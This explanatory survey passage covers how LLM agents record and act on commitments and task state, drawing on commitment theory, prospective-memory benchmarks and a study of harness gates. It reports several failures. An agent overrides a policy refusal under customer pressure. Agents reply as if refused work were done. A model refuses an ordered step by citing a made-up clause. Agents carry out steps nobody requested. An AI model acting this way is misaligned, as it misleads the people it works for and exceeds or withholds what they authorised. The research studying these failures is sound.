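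All three tests depend on the agent's own beliefs, so the agent can drop an intention without asking anybody. Doing so may be foolish, but it doesn't ignore any creditor's claim. Supplier A, by contrast, may have held stock back from other customers because of the agent's promise, and the company can't undo that by changing its mind. A therefore has the power to end the promise without a breach.

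A commitment can also exist without any matching belief or intention. Singh gives the example of offering a student a research assistantship by letter. He is committed as soon as he posts the letter, before the student has read it. If the letter gets lost, he can escape the commitment, but only because nobody else knows about the offer.

For the purchasing agent, "compare delivery times on Thursday" is an intention, and "answer A by 12 June" is a commitment. They look the same on an ordinary task list. Once the agent has settled on B, a routine that deletes tasks the current plan no longer needs can remove the comparison, but it should keep the task of answering A.

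### Who can release the agent

Language models often misjudge who may end a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in a scripted workplace chat. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later, somebody tells the assistant to cancel. Wei and colleagues say that a person has standing to cancel if they made the request, if the requester named them to decide, or if the operator's policy authorises them. A manager doesn't gain standing just by outranking the requester.

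Smaller models tended to carry out promises that the creditor had already released. Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of runs after the creditor cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway when the agenda became final.

Larger models tended to make the opposite mistake. When a colleague with no authority to cancel a promise directly cancelled it, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Some of these promises were simply forgotten, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel reduced unauthorised releases from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol.

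The experiment also shows that a record needs to state a commitment's status as well as who it is owed to. When Wei and colleagues gave Gemma-4-12B an accurate note of who it owed the promise to, the share of promises it carried out after being released from them rose from 53% to 74%. The note still listed these promises as open, and the model acted on it. Adding a line that recorded the release lowered that share to 32%.

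Five of the models also kept their own ledger of promises and changes. With the ledger, Gemma carried out only 4% of released promises. But without a policy on who may cancel, the five models recorded 42% to 85% of unauthorised cancellations as valid. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four improved by 4 to 10 points, within the margin of error. The chats were synthetic and most runs had the models' reasoning turned off, so these rates may not carry over to real offices.

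### Mishra's commitment-carrying state

In *Commitment-Carrying Agent State*, Mishra (2026), an independent researcher, proposes giving a type and a set of fields to every item that may affect the agent's future. Mishra calls all such items "commitments", including hypotheses and plans, so the term is much broader than Singh's.

The proposal addresses what Mishra calls semantic state collapse, in which observations, assumptions, obligations, plans and delegated promises all become undifferentiated text. For example, the purchasing agent might write "B can probably deliver by 20 June" on Monday, then on Friday treat that guess as something B had confirmed. Mishra also expects collapse to make agents overlook dormant constraints, lose track of the main goal when they delegate, and follow outdated plans.

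Each item in Mishra's scheme has six fields besides its content:

- Support provenance identifies the evidence behind the item.
- Validity guards are conditions that have to remain true for the item to stay in force.
- Discharge conditions determine when the item is finished.
- Ownership assigns responsibility for it.
- Priority ranks it against other items.
- Refinement links connect it to the larger item it helps to fulfil, or to the smaller ones that help to fulfil it.

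The proposed system also has a check that authorises actions, and an "epistemic firewall" that stops text the agent wrote from silently becoming evidence.

Mishra claims to prove two results. The first, on compression, is roughly that an agent will choose the same actions from a shortened state as from the full one, provided the shortened state keeps everything the agent's commitments require. The second is that delegation is safe if the sub-agent's contract refines the parent's, meaning roughly that a sub-agent that meets its own terms can't breach the parent's. A sub-agent permitted only to collect quotes could then do its whole job without committing the company to a purchase.

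Both results depend on conditions that are hard to meet in practice. Somebody has to ensure that the shortened state keeps everything, and even Wang and colleagues' registry missed some constraints. Checking that one contract refines another is also hard when both are written in ordinary English. Mishra runs no experiments but proposes benchmarks that would test, for example, whether an agent remembers a dormant constraint when it becomes relevant.

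Mishra also argues that untyped state must fail on some tasks where the right action depends on what supports a belief. This can't be true of all plain text, because a sentence can include its own source, as in "B's quote of 3 June gives a delivery date of 20 June". Typed fields have a more modest advantage, which is that software can detect an empty field and block a forbidden change, whereas prose includes the source only if the writer remembers to add it.

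### The promise to supplier A as a record

Suppose the purchasing agent emailed supplier A on 1 June: "Send us a firm quote by 5 June and you'll have our answer by 12 June." In Singh's notation, this email creates the commitment C(company, supplier A, quote by 5 June, answer by 12 June). The table shows a fuller record of the commitment on 4 June, after A has sent its quote, and what the to-do item "Answer A by 12 June" would leave out.

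| Field | Value in the record | Missing from the to-do item |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The company, acting through its purchasing agent | Who owes the answer if the model changes |
| Creditor | Supplier A | Who can waive the answer |
| Antecedent | Firm quote from A by 5 June | Whether anything is due yet |
| Consequent | Answer to that quote by the end of 12 June | Which quote the answer concerns |
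| Status and cause | Detached on 4 June by A's quote | Anything besides open and done |
| Support | The agent's email of 1 June | Evidence of what the company promised |
| Validity guard | A has not withdrawn its quote | What to check before acting |
| Priority | Above collecting more quotes | What to postpone if time is short |
| Refinement links | Part of the equipment purchase; includes drafting the reply | Which tasks depend on it |
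| If violated | Apologise and give a new date within one working day | What to do after a breach |

The support field also meets Ding and colleagues' requirement that people be able to trace an agent's outside commitments to the internal state that authorised them.

On 1 June the commitment is conditional. If A sends nothing by 5 June, it expires and the company owes no answer. A sends its quote on 4 June, so the commitment detaches, meaning the company now owes A an answer. On 10 June the company replaces the model, but the status stays the same because the company, not the model, is the debtor. How the new model takes over the work is a separate problem. If the agent tells A on 12 June that the company has chosen B, that satisfies the commitment as fully as placing an order would.

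A could also release the company from its promise. If A writes on 9 June that it has sold the stock and needs no reply, the status becomes "terminated", with A's email as the cause. The manager's instruction "don't bother answering A" would not release the company. The manager can decide to break the company's promise, but that is a cancellation by the debtor, and because the commitment has already detached, its status would become "violated".

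If the agent needs more time, it can ask A on 11 June to accept an answer on 16 June instead. If A agrees, A releases the company from the old promise and the agent creates a new one, with no breach. If the agent announces the new date without asking, it cancels the old promise and offers the new one as compensation.

If no answer has gone out when 13 June begins, the commitment is violated, even though nobody has performed an operation. An answer later that day can't satisfy it, because the promise was for 12 June. But A may still need to know, so the last field in the record creates a new commitment to apologise and give a date. Singh gives a similar example, in which a merchant who breaks a commitment to ship discounted goods must refund the payment within nine days. With a to-do list, somebody would probably tick the item when the late answer went out on 13 June, and the list would no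 longer show the breach.

Supplier A may keep its own records, and they can differ from the company's. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, point out that parties see different events when their messages are delayed. If A sent its quote just before midnight on 5 June and the company received it on 6 June, A could regard the commitment as detached while the company regarded it as expired. Each would have a timestamp to support its view.

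### What the fields can't settle

Some promises are too vague to fill all the fields. If the agent had written "we'll get back to you soon", the promise would have no date on which it became violated, and the record could stay open forever. The agent can add a date for its own use, but it should mark the date as its own interpretation and keep the original words, since A may have understood "soon" differently.

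Even "an answer by 12 June" is ambiguous. If the manager hasn't decided by then, the company may think "we need another week" counts as an answer, while A, with stock set aside, may not. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a design study of an airline booking hotel rooms for stranded passengers. The system uses signed messages, and an acceptance identifies the exact version of the offer it answers, but the paper concludes that having identical records does not guarantee that the parties will interpret them the same way. They still have to agree on what the quantities and charges mean, and on when a confirmation creates an obligation.

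Commitments can also conflict. If the manager tells the agent on 11 June to say nothing to any supplier for a week, the agent can't obey and also answer A on time. A priority field can determine which commitment the agent keeps, but if it stays silent, the company will still have broken its promise. Singh acknowledges that the strength of a commitment may need modelling in such cases, but leaves this to others. He also describes conflicts that no ranking can resolve, as when a manager's staff include his own son. The manager may then have to give up the role.

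Commitments that arise from conduct are the hardest to record. Suppose A writes "we'll hold the chairs for you until Friday, then", and the agent doesn't reply. Cristiano Castelfranchi, another of the theory's early developers, held that a party becomes committed if it knows that somebody expects something of it and doesn't deny it. For Singh, whether silence creates a commitment depends on the group's policies. In either case, software that extracts promises from the agent's messages would find nothing, because the agent didn't send one. The company could require the agent to answer or record every expectation that a supplier states, but the agent would still have to recognise A's remark as one.

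## Recognising when an obligation falls due

An agent can record the promise to supplier A correctly and still fail to act on it by 12 June. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for carrying out an intention at the right later moment, unprompted, while busy with something else, and retrospective memory for recalling a fact on request. If the manager asks "When did we promise A an answer?", the question gives the model a cue for what to look for. On 12 June there may be no such cue, and the agent may be comparing B's delivery terms. It then has to notice the date, connect it with the promise and interrupt its work.

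*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of memory on the same conversations. In one example, a user mentions that a cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. The model passes if it reminds them about the cello. The retrospective version adds a question asking where the cello is. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered at least 98% of such questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% to under 40% as the conversations grew longer. The newer GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, still gave the reminder in 93% of cases at 40,000 tokens.

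On short conversations like the one about the cello, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 57% of cases when the user hadn't asked for one and in every case when the user had. The agent's promise to A comes with no such request, which is a reason to record it as a task with its trigger, since a note to search for later may not be enough. Three memory systems that searched stored text by similarity scored between 41% and 53% overall, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1 reading the conversation itself. The search often missed the note about the cello because "I've arrived" has little in common with it.

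### What ordinary software can detect

An obligation can fall due at a certain time, after an event that reaches the agent, or after a change that the agent has to check for. The office purchase has all three:

| Trigger | Example | What software can do | What needs a judgement about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Answer A by 12 June | Compare the date with the clock | Deciding what date "early next week" meant |
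| Event | A's firm quote arrives | Match the sender and detect an attachment | Deciding whether the quote is firm |
| Change to check for | The manager's decision appears in a purchasing portal | Query the portal every hour and read the "approved" field | Interpreting "fine, if B can match the price" |

Software is the best tool for tracking times, provided the record contains a specific date. That date should leave time for the work, since an alarm at 23:59 on 12 June is no use if the answer takes an hour to draft. Software can check the portal just as reliably, but only if the record specifies where to look. A model has to judge conditions that depend on what somebody meant.

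*Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026; SLM stands for small language model) divides the work between a model and code. Each record has a trigger, an action and a status of pending, done or cancelled. A model extracts new records from incoming text and decides whether the text reschedules, changes or cancels an existing one. Code then checks the clock and filters out records that can't be due yet. For the rest, a model decides which outside sources to query and whether the replies satisfy the triggers.

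### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory in people. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. Each step describes an activity, such as making breakfast, and the agent has to choose one of three ways to continue it. The agent also sees a menu of other actions and may select any that are due. The menu mixes real tasks with decoys, under labels that change daily.

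Of the 83 tasks, 26 depend on a time and 57 on an event. Fifteen of the events appear only in a "channel", such as an inbox or an appointment portal, which the agent must query to see. It must also query the clock to know the time. Eleven updates cancel, change or reschedule tasks during the week. Before using this week of tasks, Liu and Gabriel checked that an agent could complete every task on time if it made all the necessary queries.

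The score, F1, penalises missed tasks and wrong selections alike. With TP for due tasks that the agent selected, FP for selections that weren't due, and FN for due tasks it left out, all added up over the week:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose three tasks are due. An agent that selects two of them and nothing else has an F1 of 80%. If it selects one of them and a decoy, its F1 is 40%. An agent that always selected the whole menu would catch every due task but score badly.

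Liu and Gabriel ran eight models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and several sizes of Mistral and Qwen3, in eight configurations:

| Configuration | Average F1 | Wrong selections, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 199 |
| Model keeps a to-do list of up to five items | 62.8% | 134 |
| Model may switch on a periodic nudge to check channels | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic nudge every 60 simulated minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
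| Automatic nudge every 30 simulated minutes | 57.8% | 489 |
| Three sub-agents propose queries and tasks, and a coordinator decides | 45.2% | 273 |
| Same proposals, decided by majority vote | 37.2% | 655 |
| Same proposals, decided by unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 |

The abstract attributes the best result, 65.1%, to a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the paper's tables 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the optional nudge. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration, the highest of any run.

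No configuration was best for every model. The to-do list was best for three models, the optional nudge for two, the model alone for two and the 30-minute nudge for one. The ranking of the averages depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.0% alone and 71.9% with the optional nudge, far above the larger models in its family. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list would have a slightly higher average than the optional nudge, at 65.0% against 64.1%. Each score also comes from a single run of one week, so small differences mean little.

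The scorer sorts errors into types that also apply to the office purchase. Answering A just after the deadline would be a late execution, and never answering would be a miss. Placing an order before the manager approves would be a dependency violation. If A had agreed to move the deadline to 16 June, acting on the old date would be an update violation. The scorer also records false alarms and cases where the agent chose the wrong task while another was due.

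Tasks that required checking another channel were the hardest. With the optional nudge, the models completed 10% of these, compared with 55% of tasks that required checking the clock. No configuration completed more than 17% of the channel tasks. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library channel where the notice had appeared. Checking more often was not enough to solve this, as the sub-agents made 1,661 queries, compared with 106 for the models alone, and still completed only 5% of the channel tasks. Clock failures are easier to avoid because a real harness could put the time into every prompt.

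Zhao and Wu's records did much better on the same week. DeepSeek-Chat scored 67.7% alone and 82.9% with the records. The share of tasks it missed among those carried over from an earlier day fell from 57% to zero, though there were only seven such tasks. DeepSeek-Chat's own 67.7% is a fairer baseline for the 82.9% than Liu and Gabriel's 65.1%, which Zhao and Wu use. The tiny Gemma-E2B rose from 4.2% to 66.2% but still missed 78% of the tasks affected by an update.

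### From intention to action in Pro-Memory

An agent can remember the right intention and still act too early. For example, a manager's message about the budget may remind the agent of an order without approving it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Pro-Memory, a four-phase system that separates keeping an intention from deciding to act on it.

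In the formation phase, a model reads each new observation and records any future goal that the observation supports. The record contains an identifier, the goal, any condition for acting, whether the goal is one-off or recurring, and references to the supporting observations. It leaves the choice of action open, so "Tell A our decision" could later lead to an email or a message in A's portal. The model must not infer a goal just because an action is available. For example, a working "order" button doesn't show that anyone wants to place an order.

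During maintenance, the intention stays pending even if nobody mentions it again. If A agrees to a new date, Pro-Memory attaches A's message as further evidence and leaves the original record unchanged. It also protects the supporting observations from routine deletion.

The initiation phase selects up to eight pending intentions at each step. A model compares the history behind each one with the current observation and reaches one of five judgements:

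- ACT if the goal is still open and the current evidence warrants a step towards it.
- OBSERVE if a specific missing fact is available from a permitted source.
- WAIT if the time hasn't come.
- SATISFIED if somebody has already achieved the goal.
- INVALIDATED if the goal has been withdrawn.

The model chooses a concrete action only when its judgement is ACT. On 9 June, the manager has not yet decided, so the right judgement on "tell A our decision" might be OBSERVE, followed by a query to the purchasing portal.

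In the enactment phase, Pro-Memory combines this action with those the agent already planned. A review can drop actions but not add any. The software then updates the intention based on what the agent issued, so the intention stays pending if a proposed email was never sent. Once the action is issued, a one-off intention ends, while a recurring one stays. This prevents repeats, but Bei and colleagues point out that issuing an action is not the same as achieving the goal. If the email to A bounces, Pro-Memory has already retired the intention.

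On PM-Bench, Pro-Memory scored between 70% and 76% with five different models. It beat seven alternatives on four of the models and came second to Meta's reminder agent, described below, on GLM-4.7. In one case, the user planned a call to an insurance desk, then cancelled it. Pro-Memory waited, dropped the intention after the cancellation and gave no reminder at the original time. A system that retrieved related memories proposed the call too early, and again after the cancellation.

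Some of Pro-Memory's reported scores include an optional feature that learns from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day. The alternatives didn't receive this feedback. Without the feature, Pro-Memory led the strongest alternative on PM-Bench by an average of 1.9 points across three models, equivalent to two or three tasks. Its lead was 11.5 points on ProactiveBench, which tests when to offer help that nobody has requested. Discarding pending intentions at each new event lowered PM-Bench scores by only about two points, perhaps because the acting model could still read much of the history. Replacing the linked evidence with the most recent evidence lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by more than eight points.

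### A second agent that reminds the first

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) starts from a broader problem, "behavioral state decay", in which information that should shape an agent's next action no longer does. The term covers missing or unused instructions, as well as facts and failed attempts. For example, an agent may see a command fail and later try nearly the same one. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that a reminder just before the answer helped with formatting instructions.

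Meta's remedy is a separate memory agent that monitors the working agent. Its memory bank has a knowledge part for stable facts and requirements, a procedural part for what the agent tried and what happened, and a private status field for progress and open risks, which the working agent never sees. At regular intervals, the memory agent reads the latest steps and updates the bank through a few permitted operations. It then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next step or explicitly decides not to send one.

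In the tests, this check ran at every step, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or seven more of the 85 tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. When Opus 4.6 also performed the tasks, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 points. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, but the company's records showed a regular member. Sonnet paid compensation when it worked without the memory agent, which in the other run reminded it to rely on the records.

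The evidence that the bank and the option of silence produced these gains is weaker. On τ²-Bench, Sonnet scored 61.2% with the full system, 61.5% when the memory agent had to send a reminder at every step, and 60.8% when it had no bank. Most of the improvement may therefore come from having a second, stronger model look at the work. Wu and colleagues stress the average that weights the three kinds of customer service equally, where the full system scored 64.3%, against 63.5% with constant reminders and 61.0% without the bank. Showing Sonnet the whole bank at every step worked less well on both averages. A weak memory agent can also do harm. Qwen3.5-27B slightly lowered another model's results until the researchers trained Qwen for the job.

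### Missed obligations and needless reminders

A model that reminds people more often will usually miss fewer due reminders but interrupt more often when no reminder is needed. In TriggerBench's short conversations, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting gave 98% of the due reminders but failed 56% of the cases where the risk had gone and it should have stayed silent. GPT-4o gave 63% of the due reminders and failed 17% of those cases.

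Which is better depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose ten obligations fall due during the office purchase, and missing one costs the company 200 euros on average. These invented figures compare a cautious agent with an eager one:

| | Cautious | Eager |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations caught | 6 | 9 |
| Obligations missed | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 2 | 45 |
| F1 | 67% | 28% |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 2 euros | 804 euros | 290 euros |
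| Total cost if a false alarm costs 50 euros | 900 euros | 2,450 euros |

The eager agent has three fewer misses than the cautious agent but 43 more false alarms, so it is the better choice when a miss does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. Despite its poor F1, it is much better if a false alarm is only a message that the manager can dismiss in a minute, but the cautious agent is better if a false alarm is a mistaken email to a supplier. F1 gives misses and false alarms the same weight, so it is more suitable for a benchmark than for a company deciding which agent to use.

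The same costs give a threshold for a single decision. If p is the probability that an obligation is due, a reminder is worth sending when p × 200 exceeds (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is therefore 1% for the two-euro message and 20% for the 50-euro email. This assumes that the manager gives every reminder the same attention, but if 45 of 54 reminders are needless, the manager may stop reading them and miss the nine that matter.

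The agent can therefore use a low threshold for reminding itself about A and a much higher one for sending A anything. A reminder leaves the decision to the model, whereas a gate can block the email. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested this difference on PM-Bench.

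## Showing, telling or enforcing the state of a task

The PM-Bench test was part of *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a study by Chenyu Zhang, Wonbin Kweon and Jiawei Han. Its main experiment is the most direct comparison available between an agent that rereads its transcript and one whose harness keeps structured state. Most other studies change several parts of a system at once, so it is hard to tell which change improved the score. Zhang, Kweon and Han kept the model, the tasks and the user's script the same, and varied only how strongly the record of the task influenced the agent. The harness either showed the agent the record, told it what the record implied for the current request, or refused actions that the record ruled out.

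### A task as a graph

They write the state of a task as G = (V, E, σ, α). V is the set of steps, and E is the set of prerequisites, where (u, v) means step v requires step u. In the office purchase, for example, "place the order" requires "get the manager's approval". The function σ gives each step one of four statuses. The set α contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat for the current request.

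The agent can't change a status just by claiming to have done something. A step becomes DONE only when the system has an execution receipt for it, and the other statuses follow from the prerequisites and the user's cancellations. When the user brings up a step, its status determines the right response:

| Status | When it applies | Right response | Error if the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
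| TODO | Every prerequisite is done | Carry out the step once | Omission |
| BLOCKED | A prerequisite is missing | Say what is missing | Premature execution |
| DONE | The system has a receipt | Confirm it, or repeat it if the step is in α | Re-execution, or a refused redo |
| CANCELLED | The user cancelled the step | Decline | Superseded execution |

The sixth kind of error is unrequested execution, in which the agent carries out a different step from the one the user asked for.

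Three operations revise the graph when plans change. Cancel(v) cancels a step, rewire(w, P) replaces the prerequisites of w with the set P, and relax(w, u) removes the single prerequisite u from w. Suppose choosing a supplier requires two quotes and a sample chair from B, and the manager decides to skip the sample. The harness then has to cancel the sample and rewire the choice to require only the quotes. If it only cancels the sample, the choice stays blocked because one of its prerequisites can never be met.

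This graph covers assigned steps of work. It doesn't represent creditors or deadlines, so it could record that the agent should answer supplier A, but not that the answer is owed to A or due by 12 June.

### The trap turn

Each test episode is a scripted conversation of 44 turns about a procurement project. The opening brief lists 5 to 18 steps, each with its prerequisites and a completion code. The user then asks for steps out of order and revises the plan once. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message. The new number distinguishes a new execution from a reference to an old one. Software scores these lines by exact matching, so the main results don't depend on a model's judgement.

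Every episode includes two requests for blocked steps, two new mentions of finished steps, a question about the cancelled step, and one genuine order to redo something. An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes no errors.

In one episode, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15 and booked it under work order W1941. At turn 20 the user mentioned the certificate again, in different words and with a new work-order number, but did not ask the agent to redo the step. The brief states explicitly that the agent should perform each step once, and should confirm a finished step instead of booking it again.

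With only the transcript, the agent booked the certificate a second time. With an accurate checklist, it noted that the step was already marked as done, then booked the certificate again. It acted correctly only when the harness added a line telling it the step was done and not to redo it. In the office purchase, the same error could mean the company receives two deliveries of chairs.

The trap may be slightly unfair, since a new work-order number is a hint that the user wants new work. Zhang, Kweon and Han checked the wording by having three separate sessions of Claude Fable 5, and no human raters, judge 94 such requests in light of the brief's rule. In 90 cases, at least two sessions read the request as a repeat mention.

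To find out why agents repeated finished steps, the researchers replayed 248 such turns with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. It repeated the finished step in 52 of them, and in 42 of those 52 its reply never mentioned that the step was done. It typically checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead, without checking whether the step still needed doing. The researchers call this the "fresh-order hazard". The receipt's distance back in the prompt was not the cause, because the prompts averaged only about 3,000 tokens.

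### Four ways to use the same record

The study compares four conditions, which the researchers describe as a ladder:

- **Transcript.** The agent has the brief and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist.** The harness adds a list of every step's current status to each user message.
- **Instruction.** Another model call, the matcher, works out which step the user means. The harness then adds one line about that step, for example that it is eligible and the agent should execute it now.
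- **Gate.** The agent receives the same instruction, and software refuses to book any execution that the step's status forbids.

The agent keeps the full transcript in all four. The checklist is always right because it comes directly from the program that generated the episode. For the other two, the agent's own model has to extract the graph from the brief and the user's revision, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

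Each figure is the share of 128 episodes that had no error. "Reasoning" means the model reasons at length before each reply.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | Same runs, lenient scoring | With reasoning, 10 steps | With reasoning, 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 50% | 80% | 63% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 79% | 80% | 88% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 90% | 88% | 95% | 68% |
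| Gate | 98% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B did better with each stronger use of the record. The largest gain came from the instruction, which added 29 points over the checklist. The matcher alone doesn't explain this gain, because Qwen3-235B succeeded less often when it was told which step was relevant but not what to do about it. Success also fell from 84% to 39% when the harness put the instruction in the system prompt (the standing text at the start of the input) instead of the user's message.

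The 98% score behind the gate shows that the gate's record was almost always right, but it shows very little about the model. A scripted agent with no memory that books every request it receives would score 99% behind the same gate, because the gate blocks nearly all the bookings the agent shouldn't make.

The lenient scoring also weakens the case against the checklist. Agents sometimes declined a request but quoted its code and work-order number in the refusal. The main scoring counts these lines as executions, while the lenient scoring ignores them. Under the lenient scoring, the checklist reached 79% at ten steps and the instruction 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The transcript still scored well below both.

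Reasoning narrowed the gaps between conditions by improving the weaker ones. At ten steps, the transcript condition rose from 38% to 80%, and no condition was significantly better than the one before it. At 15 steps, in a plan with more prerequisites, only the move from transcript to checklist made a significant difference. The gate condition did slightly worse with reasoning than without it, mainly because of omissions. In several cases, the model refused to carry out a step it had just been told to do, citing a clause about the project's termination that it had made up.

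### The agent's own list

In another condition, the agent kept its own status list, writing a line whenever a step's status changed. The harness displayed the list at every turn without checking it. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of episodes at 10 steps and 79% at 15, compared with 55% and 59% with the checklist that was always right.

Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that writing a status influences a model more than reading one. Some of their other results fit this explanation. When they reworded the agent's earlier booking line as ordinary prose, the agent repeated the finished step in 36% of replies, up from 21%. When they deleted that earlier reply, the agent repeated the step in 79%. Similarly, adding word-for-word excerpts of relevant past exchanges to the transcript raised success at ten steps from 38% to 67%. Paraphrases of the same history from the memory system Mem0 raised it only to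 43%, a change within the margin of error.

The advantage of the agent's own list nearly disappears with lenient scoring, at 81% against 79% for ten steps and 80% against 77% for 15. Marking a step as done also didn't reliably stop the agent from repeating it. In 44 of the 46 cases where the agent repeated a finished step on the turn that mentioned it, its list already marked the step as done.

### What limits a gate

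A gate works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, as long as the gate's record of the task is correct. One experiment tested the effect of errors in that record by randomly changing which steps were marked as done and deleting prerequisites. With an average of 0.8 errors per episode, success fell from 98% to 72%. It fell to 41% with 1.9 errors and to 6% with 6.5.

Wrongly marking a step as done was the most harmful kind of error. In the episodes with exactly one error, it caused a failure in all 12 cases, compared with 7 of 14 for wrongly marking a finished step as undone and none of 16 for deleting a prerequisite. Most of the damage came from the agent relying on the harness's instruction that the step was already done, rather than from refusals. If a faulty record marked "answer supplier A" as done, the purchasing agent would probably send no answer on 12 June, so the gate would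 have no action to refuse.

The matcher is another weak point. In the main tests, the user's requests closely followed the plan's wording. When another model reworded them, the matcher's accuracy fell only from 100% to about 98%, but the gate's success rate fell from 100% to 78% on the 64 episodes tested, and the instruction's fell from 92% to 58%. The transcript and checklist conditions did not get significantly worse. Nearly all the mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher linked to a different equipment step instead of "place the main equipment order". The agent understood the phrase when it read the transcript itself, so adding the matcher introduced the error.

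A gate also can't determine what the user wants. When a request could refer to either of two permitted steps, the right response was to ask which one the user meant. The agent with the gate instead picked one and carried it out in 32 of 111 cases, about as often as the agent with only the transcript, because the gate didn't block permitted steps. In a version of the test with working software tools, when the user asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites and then the step. Each action was permitted by the time it happened, but the user had asked for only one of them. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't requested raised success from 88% to 96%, though the difference was not significant with 50 episodes.

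A gate can stop an action but can't force one. Across 1,280 episodes with Qwen3-235B, the agent behind the gate left out 68 steps it should have carried out. In 35 cases, the record wrongly marked the step as blocked. In the other 33, the agent declined the step or booked it incorrectly. In the office purchase, a gate can prevent an order before the manager approves, but it can't make the agent write to supplier A. The harness needs a reminder or some other way to start that work.

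The agent can also mislead the user when the gate refuses a booking. In the original design, the agent learned of the refusal only at the next turn. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused bookings came with a reply that made the work look complete. When the agent learned of the refusal at once and could rewrite its reply, this happened in none of 89 refusals, and the success rate did not fall.

### A gain on airline tasks and a loss on PM-Bench

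Zhang, Kweon and Han also tried their method on two benchmarks that other researchers had built. The first was the airline section of τ²-Bench. The airline's policy forbids certain cancellations and changes, but the booking software carries them out anyway. The researchers had the agent's model turn the policy into 16 rules that software could check against the booking database. They then ran Qwen3-235B twice on each of the 50 tasks:

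| How the rules reached the agent | Tasks completed correctly | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the policy document | 39% | 26 |
| Shown alongside the booking data | 52% | 4 |
| Refused once, but allowed if the agent tried again | 49% | 8 |
| Always refused | 54% | 0 |

Allowing for the small sample, the agent completed similar numbers of tasks in all three conditions with added rules, so showing it the rules brought most of the gain. Only the gate blocked every forbidden change. When the agent could override a refusal, it sometimes did so under pressure. In one task, the simulated customer claimed that another employee had already promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead with it "as a goodwill gesture".

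The gate made no significant difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 73% without it and 75.5% with it. This smaller model rarely attempted anything the rules forbade. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in permitted changes, such as choosing the wrong flight, which a rule about eligibility doesn't catch.

On PM-Bench, Liu and Gabriel's simulated week, the gate was sometimes worse than nothing. Its menu removes tasks once they are finished, so the most common error in the procurement episodes can't occur. The researchers tried two gates. One refused any task that the matcher didn't consider due, and the other refused only tasks that the record marked as done or cancelled. These are average F1 scores over four runs:

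| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 67% | 63% |
| Agent's own to-do list | 71% | 66% |
| Record shown | 77% | 72% |
| Instruction | 71% | 72% |
| Gate that enforces the matcher's judgement | 70% | 55% |
| Gate that enforces only recorded status | 72% | 66% |

With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate that relied on it blocked about 21.5 choices per run, and nearly four out of five of those choices were correct. Showing the record worked better because the agent could see what each task was waiting for and judge for itself. But showing the record did not make the agent look for new information. Qwen3-235B missed all 15 tasks whose trigger appeared only in a channel it had to check.

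The two benchmarks suggest enforcing a rule when software can check it against reliable data, and showing the agent the record when someone has to interpret text. For example, software can block an order unless the purchasing portal's "approved" field is set. A message such as "fine, if B can match the price" needs interpretation, so the harness should show it to the agent or send it back to the manager with a question.

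Even rules that look easy to check need testing one by one. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote their own gates for the same airline tasks and compared each refusal with the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it refused an action, but the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases.

### What the episodes leave out

The procurement episodes are simpler than the office purchase. Each is a single session with the same model throughout and one cooperative user who follows a script. One program generated all of them, and they include no budgets, expiring permissions, conflicting obligations or other agents. The graph could record that ordering requires approval, but not that the 20,000 euros are available only until 30 June, or that the sub-agent may collect quotes but not accept them. In a second set of episodes, about software releases,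 the instruction and the gate again helped but the checklist didn't.

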